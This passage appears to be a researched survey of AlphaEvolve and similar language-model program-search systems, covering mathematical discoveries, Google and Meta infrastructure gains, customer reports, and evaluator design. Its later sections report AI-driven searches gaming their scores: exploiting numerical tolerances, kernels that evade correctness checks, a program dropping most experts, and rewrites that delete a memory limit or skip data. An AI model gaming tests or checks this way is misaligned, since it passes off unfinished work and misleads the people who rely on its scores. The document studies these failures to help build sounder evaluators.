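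Their own contribution was to remove the complex numbers. A suitable change of coordinates turns one correct algorithm into another with the same number of products, and they found a change that makes all of AlphaEvolve's weights rational. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026), by the same three mathematicians, gives a version in which rounding errors grow more slowly when a computer works with a limited number of digits. In one standard measure, the error bound for their earlier version grew with matrix size n as n^2.628. The bound for the new version grows as n^2.335, but the algorithm uses somewhat more operations overall. AlphaEvolve's evaluator had ensured that the algorithm was correct in exact arithmetic, but its score did not include the number of additions or the effect of rounding errors.

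### One tool on 67 problems

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of AlphaEvolve in mathematics. The team, which included Terence Tao, tried it on 67 solved and unsolved problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Writing the evaluator and prompt for each problem took up to a few hours on average. AlphaEvolve usually evolved programs that search for a good object, as in Novikov and colleagues' work. For some problems, the team used what they call generalizer mode, in which a program must produce a construction for any size n and the evaluator tests it on many sizes.

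According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems and matched it for 36. It fell short on the other eight. Some of the 36 matches could not have been improvements, because the known result was already optimal. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert in the relevant area could perhaps have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two for each.

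The prompts mattered a great deal. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it. One task was to place as many points as possible on a 64×64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had placed 110 and suspected that 112 were possible, but failed to find such an arrangement in months of trying. The team told AlphaEvolve that good solutions were probably almost symmetric, with most points near the edge, and after a few days it found a way to place 112.

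In another case, the team asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every grid point lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q of the q² points in the plane. When the prompt mentioned that one could leave out about q^(3/2), it found such sets almost immediately. Gains like this from a hint make it hard to say how much of a result is due to the search and how much to the person using it.

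The language model can also supply past results. The team once thought AlphaEvolve had clearly beaten the best known construction for a related problem in four dimensions, but then found essentially the same construction in an earlier paper. Tao (2025), in the blog post *math discovery at scale*, leaves open whether the model had seen it in training. He is more confident about constructions that beat everything in the literature, since the model cannot have copied those.

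A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how closely the program found can match what the evaluator tests. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n×n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, which gives 2,112 tiles for the original question's 2025×2025 grid. The prompt asked for a construction that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found a program that is optimal for all perfect squares but inconsistent for other sizes.

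A search can also find something useful that the score does not measure. In October 2025, a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of orderings of n items with a large d-invariant, a number that describes how complicated the set of orderings between them is. Quanta Magazine reports that AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code, which shrank to about five when n was a power of 2. The group discovered from the short version that the orderings in between form a high-dimensional cube, which nobody had noticed in 50 years of work on the subject.

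### Exploits in the verification code

Many of the evaluators for the 67 problems checked exact mathematical conditions only approximately. Tao writes that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits' in the verification code". It found degenerate solutions, as well as approximate ones that scored well because the scoring was too forgiving. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon" and say one common cause is that the evaluator can test a condition only at selected points when it must hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative and the evaluator checks it at 1,000 points, the function can dip below zero between them.

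Tao's main example is Paul Erdős's question of whether there is a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Mathematicians have found polygons that work for three, but nobody knows whether one exists for four. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve soon put many of the vertices in almost the same place, so the evaluator counted their distances as equal.

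Suppose 12 points lie on a circle of radius 1 in three evenly spaced clusters of four, each 10⁻¹² wide. The points are the vertices of a convex polygon. From any vertex, the distances to the four points of another cluster differ by at most 10⁻¹², so an evaluator with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ accepts them as equal. Every vertex passes because it appears to have four others at the same distance, but the polygon is not a solution, since a vertex on a circle can have at most two others at exactly the same distance. A smaller tolerance would not help, because the search could also shrink the clusters, up to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

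The published study uses a score that penalizes polygons whose vertices crowd together. It scales each polygon so that the largest distance between vertices is 1, measures how much the four most nearly equal distances from a vertex differ, and divides this error by the square of the shortest side. If the shortest side is 10⁻¹² or less, the error grows by a factor of at least 10²⁴. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, but none in which every vertex has four.

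Taken literally, the published formula can rank a wrong polygon above a true solution, because it expresses the error as a ratio, which equals 1 rather than 0 for a perfect match. A true solution with a shortest side of 0.1 would have a penalty of 1/0.01 = 100, while a polygon with a shortest side of 0.2 whose distances are off by 10% would have a penalty of only 1.1/0.04 = 27.5. The actual code may subtract 1 from the ratio, which would fix this.

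Tao generally recommends exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the true value. With enough digits, it could prove that the distances in the clustered polygon differ. It cannot by itself prove that two distances are equal, because the true values can differ even when their ranges overlap. Confirming a real solution would take exact formulas for the coordinates or a separate proof that an exact solution exists near the approximate one.

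Exact arithmetic can also narrow the search. In one experiment, the team wanted to arrange points and lines so that as many points as possible lie on the lines. They could not reliably check whether a point is exactly on a line using ordinary computer arithmetic, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the check exact but excluded arrangements that cannot be drawn on such a grid.

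For problems about touching or moving shapes, the team used other safeguards. One problem is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch each other. Two of them touch if the distance between their axes is exactly twice the radius, and the score measured how far each pair was from this. Almost parallel cylinders that met extremely far away could have scored well because of numerical errors, so the evaluator required all contacts to lie within a cube of side 100. In two hours, AlphaEvolve reached a total error of about 10⁻²³. This is not a proof. Other mathematicians had already proved that such an arrangement exists, and Georgiev and colleagues say similar techniques could turn the new approximation into a proof. For eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003.

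The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can be moved around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a series of positions, and the evaluator worked out the largest shape that could follow it. If the evaluator checked only those positions, part of the sofa could pass through a wall while moving from one to the next. The team therefore broke the path into very small steps and counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. For example, if no point moves more than 0.001 during a step, a point that starts more than 0.001 from the wall cannot cross it.

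With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the area of the sofa that a mathematician had recently proved optimal. In a three-dimensional version with two turns, it set a record with a shape whose volume is at least 1.81, while the two previous candidates had estimated volumes of 1.74 and 1.77. The team believes the new shape's true volume is about 1.84, slightly above the lower bound that the conservative score guarantees.

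### The evaluator as part of the mathematics

The geometer Gergely Bérczi, an early outside user of AlphaEvolve, treats the evaluator as the mathematical specification of the experiment. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026), he describes about ten runs on each of three open problems, with each run lasting from a few hours to two days. He found several short runs more useful than one long one because he could close loopholes and improve the test cases between runs.

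One of Bérczi's problems concerns Latin squares, grids where every symbol appears once in each row and column. Each square has a sign, plus or minus, and the Alon–Tarsi conjecture states that for grids of even size, the numbers of plus and minus squares differ. Bérczi evolved a function meant to pair squares of opposite sign. The pairs cancel out, so a proof would only have to deal with the squares left over. His evaluator rewards the function for changing the sign only if applying it twice returns the original square. Without this requirement, a function could change every sign but pair almost nothing, by sending all plus squares to one minus square and all minus squares to one plus square.

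Another loophole is that a program might depend on how the points of a network are numbered in the test cases, even though renumbering them does not change the network. Bérczi's evaluators typically renumber each case in several random ways and use the worst score, or something close to it. If the worst score is used, a program that scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2 on three numberings of the same network gets 0.2, rather than its average of 0.73.

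These evaluators check their test cases strictly, but the conjectures cover infinitely many others, so Bérczi presents the results as new conjectures and algorithms, not proofs. He also had Gemini models suggest and write code for both the evaluators and the parts that AlphaEvolve would evolve. This saves time but makes it more important for someone to check the evaluator, since similar models may make the same mistakes in the evaluator and in the code it scores.

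*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents 113 mostly unsolved problems for testing language models. Many require an exact formula for a constant that is known only numerically. The evaluator accepts a formula that matches the constant to 20 digits, or to all known digits if there are fewer than 20. Because a formula with enough adjustable numbers could be fitted to any 20 digits, the prompt includes at most five digits, and a separate language model screens answers for forbidden shortcuts. Wang and colleagues regard a formula that passes as a high-confidence conjecture until someone proves it.

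### What a formal proof checks

A formal proof can cover the cases that an evaluator cannot test. It is written in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. Georgiev and colleagues used one for Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make these sets as small as possible. AlphaEvolve's evaluator tested each construction on many large primes p, where p is the number of positions along each side of the grid. These tests did not show whether the construction works for all the primes it is meant for.

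For a three-dimensional construction, the team gave AlphaEvolve's program to Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for long reasoning. Deep Think produced a written proof and a formula for the size of the set. The team compared the formula's values with the actual sizes for several primes. Another Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, one of the new constructions has at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. When p is 13, this bound is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points.

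The method worked only for fairly simple proofs that relied on results already in Lean's mathematical library. In four dimensions, Deep Think's argument involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula for the size to compare with computed values, so the team checked the proof by hand. In both cases, AlphaEvolve selected programs by their scores on the tested primes, and the proofs came only after the search.

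Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but it can't check that the statement is the one the mathematicians meant. Suppose someone defined a Kakeya set in Lean as a set that contains a line in some direction, instead of in every direction. A single line of p points would then qualify, and Lean would accept a proof that Kakeya sets can be that small. A person would have to compare the definition with the intended problem to find the error.

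A similar slip appears in another of the 67 problems, which asks for a large set of numbers in which the product of any two, plus 1, is divisible by a square greater than 1. According to the paper, the score subtracts a penalty for every pair that has this property, when it should penalise the pairs that lack it. The score as described would penalise every pair in the best known set, which consists of 7, 32, 57 and so on in steps of 25. AlphaEvolve easily found that set, so the error is probably only in the description.

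## Scores that measure data centres, kernels and chips

In mathematics, AlphaEvolve's evaluator could often check the finished object completely. But a search for faster software or cheaper hardware has to establish both that the new code is correct and that the gain will carry over to real workloads. Novikov and colleagues describe four such searches at Google.

| Task | Editable part | Score | Correctness | Check outside the search | Reported gain |
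|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | Function that ranks machines | Results in a data-centre simulator | Guaranteed by the design | Unseen workloads, then the whole fleet | 0.7% of computing resources recovered |
| Matrix multiplication kernel | Rule that chooses tile sizes | Runtime on real chips | Guaranteed by the design | Held-out input shapes | 23% faster kernel, 1% less Gemini training time |
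| Chip circuit | Description of the circuit | Area and power | Verification of the final proposal | Review by chip designers | No figure |
| Attention code | Code generated by a compiler | Execution time | Comparison on random inputs | Expert confirmation for all inputs | 32% and 15% faster |

### Placing jobs on machines

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. Each job needs processing power (CPU) and memory, and each machine has a limited amount of both. If a machine runs out of memory while half of its processor cores are idle, no further job fits and the idle cores are wasted. Such leftovers are called stranded resources. The task is online bin packing again, except that each item has two sizes, its CPU and memory requirements.

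AlphaEvolve could edit only a function that takes a job's requirements and a machine's free capacity and returns a score. Borg first finds the available machines with room for the job, and the function only influences which of them Borg picks. A bad function could waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine that is too small. Novikov and colleagues therefore call the decisions "effectively correct by construction".

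The search started from the function that Borg was already using and arrived at this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free CPU that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ. The function therefore favours machines on which the job would take equal shares of the free CPU and memory.

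Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5, and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. Machine B has 4 cores and 64 GB free, so c is 0.5 and m is 0.125, and the score is −(0.5 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 4) = −4.875. The job goes to machine A. Two such jobs would fill A exactly, while on B they would take all the cores and strand 48 GB of memory.

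The first two terms favour machines with more free capacity. A third machine with 20 cores and 80 GB free would score −2.2 and win, whereas best fit would choose the machine with the least free capacity that still fits the job. An engineer can see this from one line of code, and can also see that the formula, as printed, divides by zero if a job requests no CPU or no memory. The team gave this readability as one reason for choosing AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, along with better performance and easier deployment.

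The design guarantees valid placements but not efficient ones. The evaluator measured efficiency in a simulator, using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity across Google's fleet. The score is a proxy, because a function could score well by being tuned to old workloads or by benefiting from a difference between the simulator and a real data centre. A test on recent workloads not used in the search addressed the first risk. If that test also ran in the simulator, only deployment could address the second.

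Google then switched its fleet to the new function. According to Novikov and colleagues, measurements after the switch confirmed the simulator's results, and the function recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. They do not explain how they estimated what the old function would have stranded. Comparing data centres that used the old and new functions during the same weeks would provide stronger evidence than comparing with earlier months, when the jobs were different.

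### Tile sizes for training Gemini

An accelerator chip multiplies large matrices in pieces called tiles, because its fastest memory is small. If the tiles are squares of side t, multiplying two n×n matrices means loading about 2n³/t numbers into that memory. For n = 4,096, that is about 1.07 billion loads when t = 128 and half as many when t = 256. Larger tiles save time until they no longer fit. The best size also depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip, and how much memory the surrounding code needs.

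Engineers can search for the best tile sizes for one shape and repeat the search whenever the shape changes, or they can write a rule that chooses sizes for any shape, which takes expert knowledge and a lot of time. AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule for an important kernel used to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve could change how the kernel divides up the multiplication but not the mathematical operation. Different tile sizes all compute the same product, though they may change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and so the rounding of the last digits.

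The score was the kernel's runtime on real TPUs, Google's own accelerator chips, so it did not depend on a simulator's accuracy. Overfitting was still a risk, because a rule could list the best sizes for every shape in the evaluator and do badly on all others. To guard against this, the team automatically collected shapes from the kernel's users, gave half to the search and held out the other half for testing. Both halves came from the same users, so the test covers the shapes they were working with at the time, but future models may need different ones.

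The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the existing expert-designed rule did, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so an overall saving of 1% implies that the kernel had accounted for roughly 5% of training time. The published 23% is an average across all kernels, without a separate figure for the held-out shapes. The search took days, compared with several months of engineering work. Google now uses the rule in production, so Gemini models have helped to speed up the training of Gemini.

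### Removing bits from a circuit

In the third case, AlphaEvolve tried to reduce the area and power consumption of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. It edited the circuit's description in Verilog, a language hardware engineers use to specify circuits. Unlike a new tile size, an edit to the circuit can make it compute wrong results, and nobody can rewire a chip after manufacture. The final proposal therefore had to pass verification, and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct.

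The successful edit removed unnecessary bits. For example, the sum of two 8-bit numbers is at most 510, which fits into 9 bits. If a circuit set aside 12 bits for it, three would always be zero, and removing them would save wiring without changing any result. A computer could confirm this by testing all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs. Two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, too many to test, so for larger circuits engineers use tools that prove two designs equivalent. Novikov and colleagues do not name the verification methods they used.

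This is the least impressive of the four gains, because the chip would probably have lost those bits anyway. Synthesis tools, which later turn the Verilog into a network of logic gates, independently found the same simplification. The team presents the result mainly as a demonstration that AlphaEvolve can improve a design early on, in a language that engineers can read. Google included the change in an upcoming TPU but published no figures for area or power.

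### Rewriting attention code

The fourth search worked on code that a compiler had already optimised. Attention is the core computation of transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. XLA, the compiler in Google's system, translates attention code into machine instructions through a series of intermediate versions. Engineers normally read these versions only for debugging, but AlphaEvolve edited them directly. It worked on one configuration of a transformer that Google runs at large scale on GPUs (graphics processors, the most common accelerator chips), and the score was execution time.

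In this design, an edit could change the code's output. The evaluator checked for this by running every candidate on random inputs and comparing the results with those of the original code. Such tests easily miss rare errors. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, then 100 random tests have a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of missing it.

Some faults may never show up on typical random inputs. Attention code calculates exponentials, and it normally subtracts the largest value first because e⁸⁹ is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number. A candidate that skipped the subtraction would run slightly faster and match the original on random inputs between −6 and 6, but it would fail in use once a value reached 89.

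For this reason, the random tests could only filter candidates during the search. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. The team suggests that compilers could adopt these improvements, but does not say that Google has deployed the new code.

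Correctness by construction is an advantage in long searches because no ranking function can cause an invalid placement, however many the search tries. When programs are tested on samples instead, every additional candidate is another chance for a wrong program to pass. If one in 10,000 wrong candidates passed, a search that produced 5,000 of them would have a 39% chance of accepting at least one. However, the guarantee requires a narrower search, so a search over rules for tile sizes cannot find a new way of computing attention.

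### What Google has reported since

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, added that it had proposed a circuit so counterintuitive and efficient that Google built it into the chips. He may mean a different circuit from the one in the 2025 paper, since removing unneeded bits is not really counterintuitive. The announcement again gives no figures for area or power.

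Spanner, one of Google's databases, stores new data in sorted files and regularly merges them into larger ones, so it writes the same data to disk several times. The ratio of the amount it writes to the amount in the original request is called write amplification. Google reports that AlphaEvolve reduced this ratio by 20% by improving the rules for merging. If Spanner had written 10 bytes for every byte a user stored, for example, it would now write 8. Rules that only decide when to merge which files should not affect the stored data, but Google has not described what the search could edit or how the evaluator checked the changes.

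Novikov and colleagues also credit AlphaEvolve with insights for new compiler strategies that reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%, but they do not say which software. A possible source is *Magellan* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to evolve the rules by which a compiler chooses optimisations. Its experiments ran on Google's internal version of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. In some, a separate program called Vizier tuned the numbers in the evolved rules, so the language model only had to find a good form for each rule.

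Google also says that AlphaEvolve found more efficient cache replacement policies in two days, where earlier work had taken people months. A cache is a small, fast memory for data that a processor is likely to need again, and a replacement policy determines what to discard when the cache is full. The policy affects a program's speed but not its results, so correctness is again ensured by design.

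The announcement does not name a study, but *ArchAgent* (2026) fits the description. Its successor, *ArchAgent v2* (2026), explains that the evaluator ran each policy on many recorded workloads in the ChampSim simulator and scored it by how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle. The prompt limited each policy to 48 KB for its own records, because a real chip has little room for them. Within a month, the search found policies that beat the best existing ones by 0.9% on a heavily studied set of single-core workloads and by more than 5.3% on public recordings of Google's multicore workloads.

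These gains are simulated and can depend heavily on the workloads. *Agentic Architect* (2026) evolved a cache policy from Mockingjay, the strongest existing policy in its comparison. Mockingjay estimates how soon a program will need each piece of data again. When it had no estimate, it let data that the program would use only once displace data that it would use again. The evolved policy recognises such single-use data and keeps it out of the cache. It beat Mockingjay by 0.55% on one core and 0.44% on four. On Google workloads that the search had not used, both policies did much worse, although the evolved one was still about 1.2% ahead. The evolved policy had inherited the weakness from Mockingjay, and fixing it would not have raised the score on any of the recordings used in the search.

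### Customers who write their own evaluators

Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers before making it generally available on 9 July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, explain that the customer's computers fetch candidate programs from Google, run and score them with the customer's own evaluator, and return the scores. Google asks for a deterministic evaluator, which always gives the same program the same score. Measured runtimes vary, so an evaluator for speed can only approximate this, for instance by averaging many runs.

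This arrangement leaves customers responsible for making sure the evaluator is sound. JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, reports that AlphaEvolve improved the performance of its software by 15–20%. Its director of engineering stresses that engineers are still responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 candidates. It reports that the model's quality also improved. This check is important because a program can easily train a model faster by training it less.

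Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to optimise kernels on its Frontier supercomputer. The evaluator compiled and ran every candidate on Frontier's chips and checked whether the results were accurate enough. The laboratory calls this an encouraging first step but does not report a speed-up figure.

Some customers used scores that measure their goal less directly. The retailer Coolblue searched for a better 28-day forecast of demand and reduced the error by more than 5%. The score combined the error over the first week with the error over the whole period, and penalised forecasts that were too low, because these can leave the shop without stock. Accuracy on past sales is a reasonable guide to accuracy on future sales, but, unlike the rules of matrix multiplication, shoppers' habits can change.

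These reports come from organisations outside Google, but Google chose and published them, and each customer measured its own results. Some support a claim only in general terms. For example, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% for the sequencing company PacBio, but a senior director at PacBio confirms only "meaningfully higher accuracy".

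### Kernel search at Meta

Meta runs a similar search, KernelEvolve, for the models that choose advertisements on its platforms. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta runs more than 1,500 such models on chips from NVIDIA and AMD and on its own MTIA chips. Every type of chip needs its own kernels, and an expert may spend two to eight weeks on a single kernel. KernelEvolve prompts language models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5, to write and revise kernels. It can choose which kernel to revise next by an evolutionary method or another kind of search.

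The score is the standard version's running time divided by the new kernel's. The standard version is written in PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks, and compiled. If it takes 6 milliseconds and the kernel takes 2, the score is 3. A kernel that crashes or fails the correctness check scores 0.

The correctness check runs both versions on the same test inputs and accepts small differences. It uses a PyTorch function that passes a value a if it is close enough to the reference value b:

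|a − b| ≤ α + ρ · |b|

The absolute tolerance α matters mostly for values near zero, and the relative tolerance ρ for large ones. Meta adjusts both to the precision of the arithmetic. With ρ = 0.01 and a negligible α, the check would accept 100.9 in place of 100 but not 101.1. Meta's blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) instead describes the check as one of "bitwise accuracy", which would require every bit to match. Such a check would reject many good kernels, because adding numbers in a different order can change the last bits.

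The check is only as good as its reference and its test inputs. In KernelEvolve, each generated file contains the new kernel, the PyTorch reference and the code that produces the test inputs. If the search could alter the reference or the input code, it could raise the score by making the reference slower or the inputs easier. The language model's instructions also forbid wrapping an existing library function and presenting it as a new kernel. Other kernel searches have produced this kind of exploit.

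*KernelEvolve* reports a correct kernel for all 160 basic operations on each of three types of chip. But for a simple addition, the best kernel after 50 steps scored only 0.7, which means it was slower than the compiled PyTorch version. For operations from Meta's own models, the speed-ups range from 1.25 to 17 times.

These speedups depend on what the kernel is compared with. One kernel performs a one-dimensional convolution, which compresses a user's long history of events into a shorter summary. On the largest batch of production data in 16-bit arithmetic, it was 2.3 times as fast as PyTorch's standard function, but only 1.6 times as fast as a common workaround that treats the data as two-dimensional. On a much larger input shape, it took about twice as long as the workaround. A company that used the kernel for every input shape would therefore slow down some of its models.

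Speed-ups of whole models are smaller but more informative than those of single kernels. Meta reports that KernelEvolve let one ads model handle over 60% more requests on NVIDIA chips than a version that already used highly optimised kernels. It also reports that KernelEvolve raised the training throughput of another model on MTIA chips by over 25%.

A new kernel can also be valuable because it lets a chip run a step it otherwise couldn't. If a chip has no kernel for a data preparation step, Meta has to run that step on separate servers and send the results across the network. In one example, 99% of requests finished within 97 milliseconds with the separate servers and within 61 milliseconds without them.

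Meta also trains smaller language models on the records of past searches, using the measured speed of their kernels as the reward, so a flaw in the evaluator could carry over into later searches.

### Gains on the test bench and in use

Google and Meta each reported the figures for their own infrastructure. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements without Borg's workloads, Gemini's training code or the companies' chips. Anyone could try the published scheduling formula on other workloads, but that would not confirm Google's 0.7% figure. AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are much easier to verify, because anyone can download the weights of a matrix multiplication algorithm and check the equations. A major conference on computer architecture accepted Meta's paper, so reviewers have examined the method, but they had to take the production figures on trust.

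Public tests of other systems suggest that measurements in production are worth requiring. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels that score well in isolated tests routinely perform worse in the software that companies use to serve language models. The usual tests run a single kernel on one chip with artificial inputs and a simplified interface. In a real system, the kernel has to work with a compiler and many other kernels, and small numerical errors can add up across a large model.

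*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tries to make the test more realistic. Its benchmark has 30 operations with 440 input shapes, all taken from records of a working cluster, and gives more weight to operations that use more of the cluster's time. It compares each kernel's speed with the theoretical limit set by the chip's computing power and memory speed. The best of six coding agents reached only about 10% of that limit. Many of the kernels that passed the correctness tests did so by calling PyTorch's existing code.

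These were general coding agents that had not run a long search. The same study also describes an agent that repeatedly measures and revises its kernels, using a large library of reference code. In a case study, this agent replaced the calls to PyTorch with real kernels that were at least as fast as hand-tuned kernels used in production. *Kernel-Smith* (2026), which evolves kernels and also trains its language model for the task, reports successful use in SGLang and LMDeploy, two open-source systems for serving language models. Because both systems are public, other developers can run the kernels in them and measure the gains.

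## Programs that scored well without doing the task

A company soon learns whether a new kernel is really faster when it puts the kernel into production, but a kernel that has only been published doesn't get that test until other people try to use it. In February 2025, outsiders ran such a test on the AI CUDA Engineer, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI.

### Kernels that avoided the correctness check

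The AI CUDA Engineer used language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, and then evolved the resulting kernels for speed. Sakana AI claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Outside users could not reproduce the gains with the published kernels. Within days, the company admitted that a memory-handling flaw in its evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

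The tasks came from KernelBench, a public collection of 250 neural-network computations written in PyTorch. The evaluator was supposed to compare each kernel's output with PyTorch's and then time both. According to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), Sakana AI averaged its timings over 2,000 runs. Averaging reduces random variation, but it does not correct the timing of a kernel that skips part of the work, because the work is skipped in every run.

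Some KernelBench tasks allow a kernel to skip the work and still return the right answer. One of them multiplies two matrices, keeps only the largest value in each row, subtracts the row's mean and applies a function that turns 0 into 0. Since each row has only one value left, the mean equals that value and the result is always zero. A kernel can therefore write zeros without multiplying anything. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* acknowledges that this could count as a valid optimisation, but the kernel's speed does not show how fast it would multiply matrices. The study's language-model agents took the shortcut so often that the team dropped the task. These agents repeatedly revised one kernel, without an evolutionary population.

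Sakana AI's researchers later examined the problem themselves in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer version of their evolutionary search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some kernels that had passed KernelBench's checks showed false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and a few of these can dominate an average. For example, if 195 tasks averaged 1.49, five tasks with a false speed-up of 67 would raise the overall average to 3.13.

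The team's stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel from several starting states and with several input configurations. It also measures running time in more than one way and includes the backward pass, the extra computation needed to train a network. On these tasks, the best forward-pass kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as standard PyTorch, and the backward-pass gains were smaller. A 2.5-fold speedup is far more ordinary than the 100-fold figure from February, though the two are not directly comparable because the tasks differ.

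Even with better correctness checks, the search still optimised each kernel's speed for a single input configuration. When Lange and colleagues tried other input shapes, the kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while those for a larger block of an image-recognition network kept it. A kernel that contains no exploit may therefore still give a smaller speedup than expected to a user with different input shapes.

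The kernels from February 2025 are still a common point of comparison, because Sakana AI published about 30,000 of them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* compares its results with the fastest correct kernel in the archive for each of 59 tasks. A language model first reviewed each kernel's code, so the comparison did not rely on the archive's record of which kernels were correct. If the model judged that a kernel gamed the task or merely called PyTorch's library, the researchers moved on to the next fastest.

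### Missing experts, missing data and a deleted limit

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that performance problems in computer systems research suit this kind of search because correctness is usually easy to verify. For example, one can check that a load balancer has scheduled every task. The UC Berkeley team ran the open-source systems OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA on ten such problems. GEPA uses a language model's written reflections on earlier results to guide its changes. Several of the team's searches initially lacked such a correctness check.

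One problem was balancing work across GPUs for language models built from many small networks, called experts. The model sends each token to only a few experts, and some experts are much busier than others. If the busy ones are on the same GPU, the other GPUs have to wait for it. The evolved program decides how many copies of each expert to make and where to put them. Its score combines its own running time with a balance factor, which is the average number of tokens per GPU divided by the number on the busiest GPU.

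The search produced a program that gave zero weight to 97% of the experts, a shortcut that can raise the balance factor while leaving tokens unprocessed. Suppose four GPUs handle 80, 40, 40 and 40 tokens. The balance factor is the average load divided by the maximum, which is 50/80, or 0.625. If a program leaves out most of the experts, so that each GPU has one expert handling 20 tokens, the balance factor rises to a perfect 1, although 120 of the 200 tokens have no expert to process them. Cheng and colleagues fixed the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

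The search still produced a useful program, which rearranged the experts in 1.51 milliseconds in the team's final results. An unpublished implementation from a leading AI laboratory took 19.5 milliseconds and achieved about the same balance.

A second problem was to place language models on GPUs as cheaply as possible without exceeding each GPU's memory. The team let the language model rewrite the whole program file, and one rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Using the missing variable caused an error that would normally have stopped the program, but the new code caught the error and continued, so the limit no longer had any effect. A reviewer could easily mistake this for good practice, because programmers often catch errors to keep a small fault from bringing down a large system.

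Whole-file rewrites also spoiled a search for cheap ways to copy data to several cloud regions. The search was meant to improve only the function that chooses the routes, but one rewritten program reduced the cost by 90% by not sending some of the data. A saving that large should have raised doubts, since none of the three systems beat the published human solution with a valid program. That solution cost 626 in the simulator's units, and the best average result of any system was 690.

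On a fourth task, improving how several language-model agents work together, some candidates bypassed one stage of the evaluation and got high scores without doing the whole job.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that whole-file rewrites make gaming more frequent and more subtle than small edits do. They give no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown. The conclusion is plausible because a model that rewrites an entire file can also change limits, bookkeeping and error handling. But rewrites also allow programs with a very different structure, so the team advises starting with small edits and switching to rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They also advise removing all code that does not need to change before switching.

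This advice assumes that the search system keeps small edits inside the editable region. If it does not, a one-line edit can delete a memory limit, just as a complete rewrite can.

### A cache policy that kept everything

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them for each token it writes. For a long prompt, the cache can take up as much memory as the model's weights. An eviction policy saves memory by discarding the entries the model is least likely to need.

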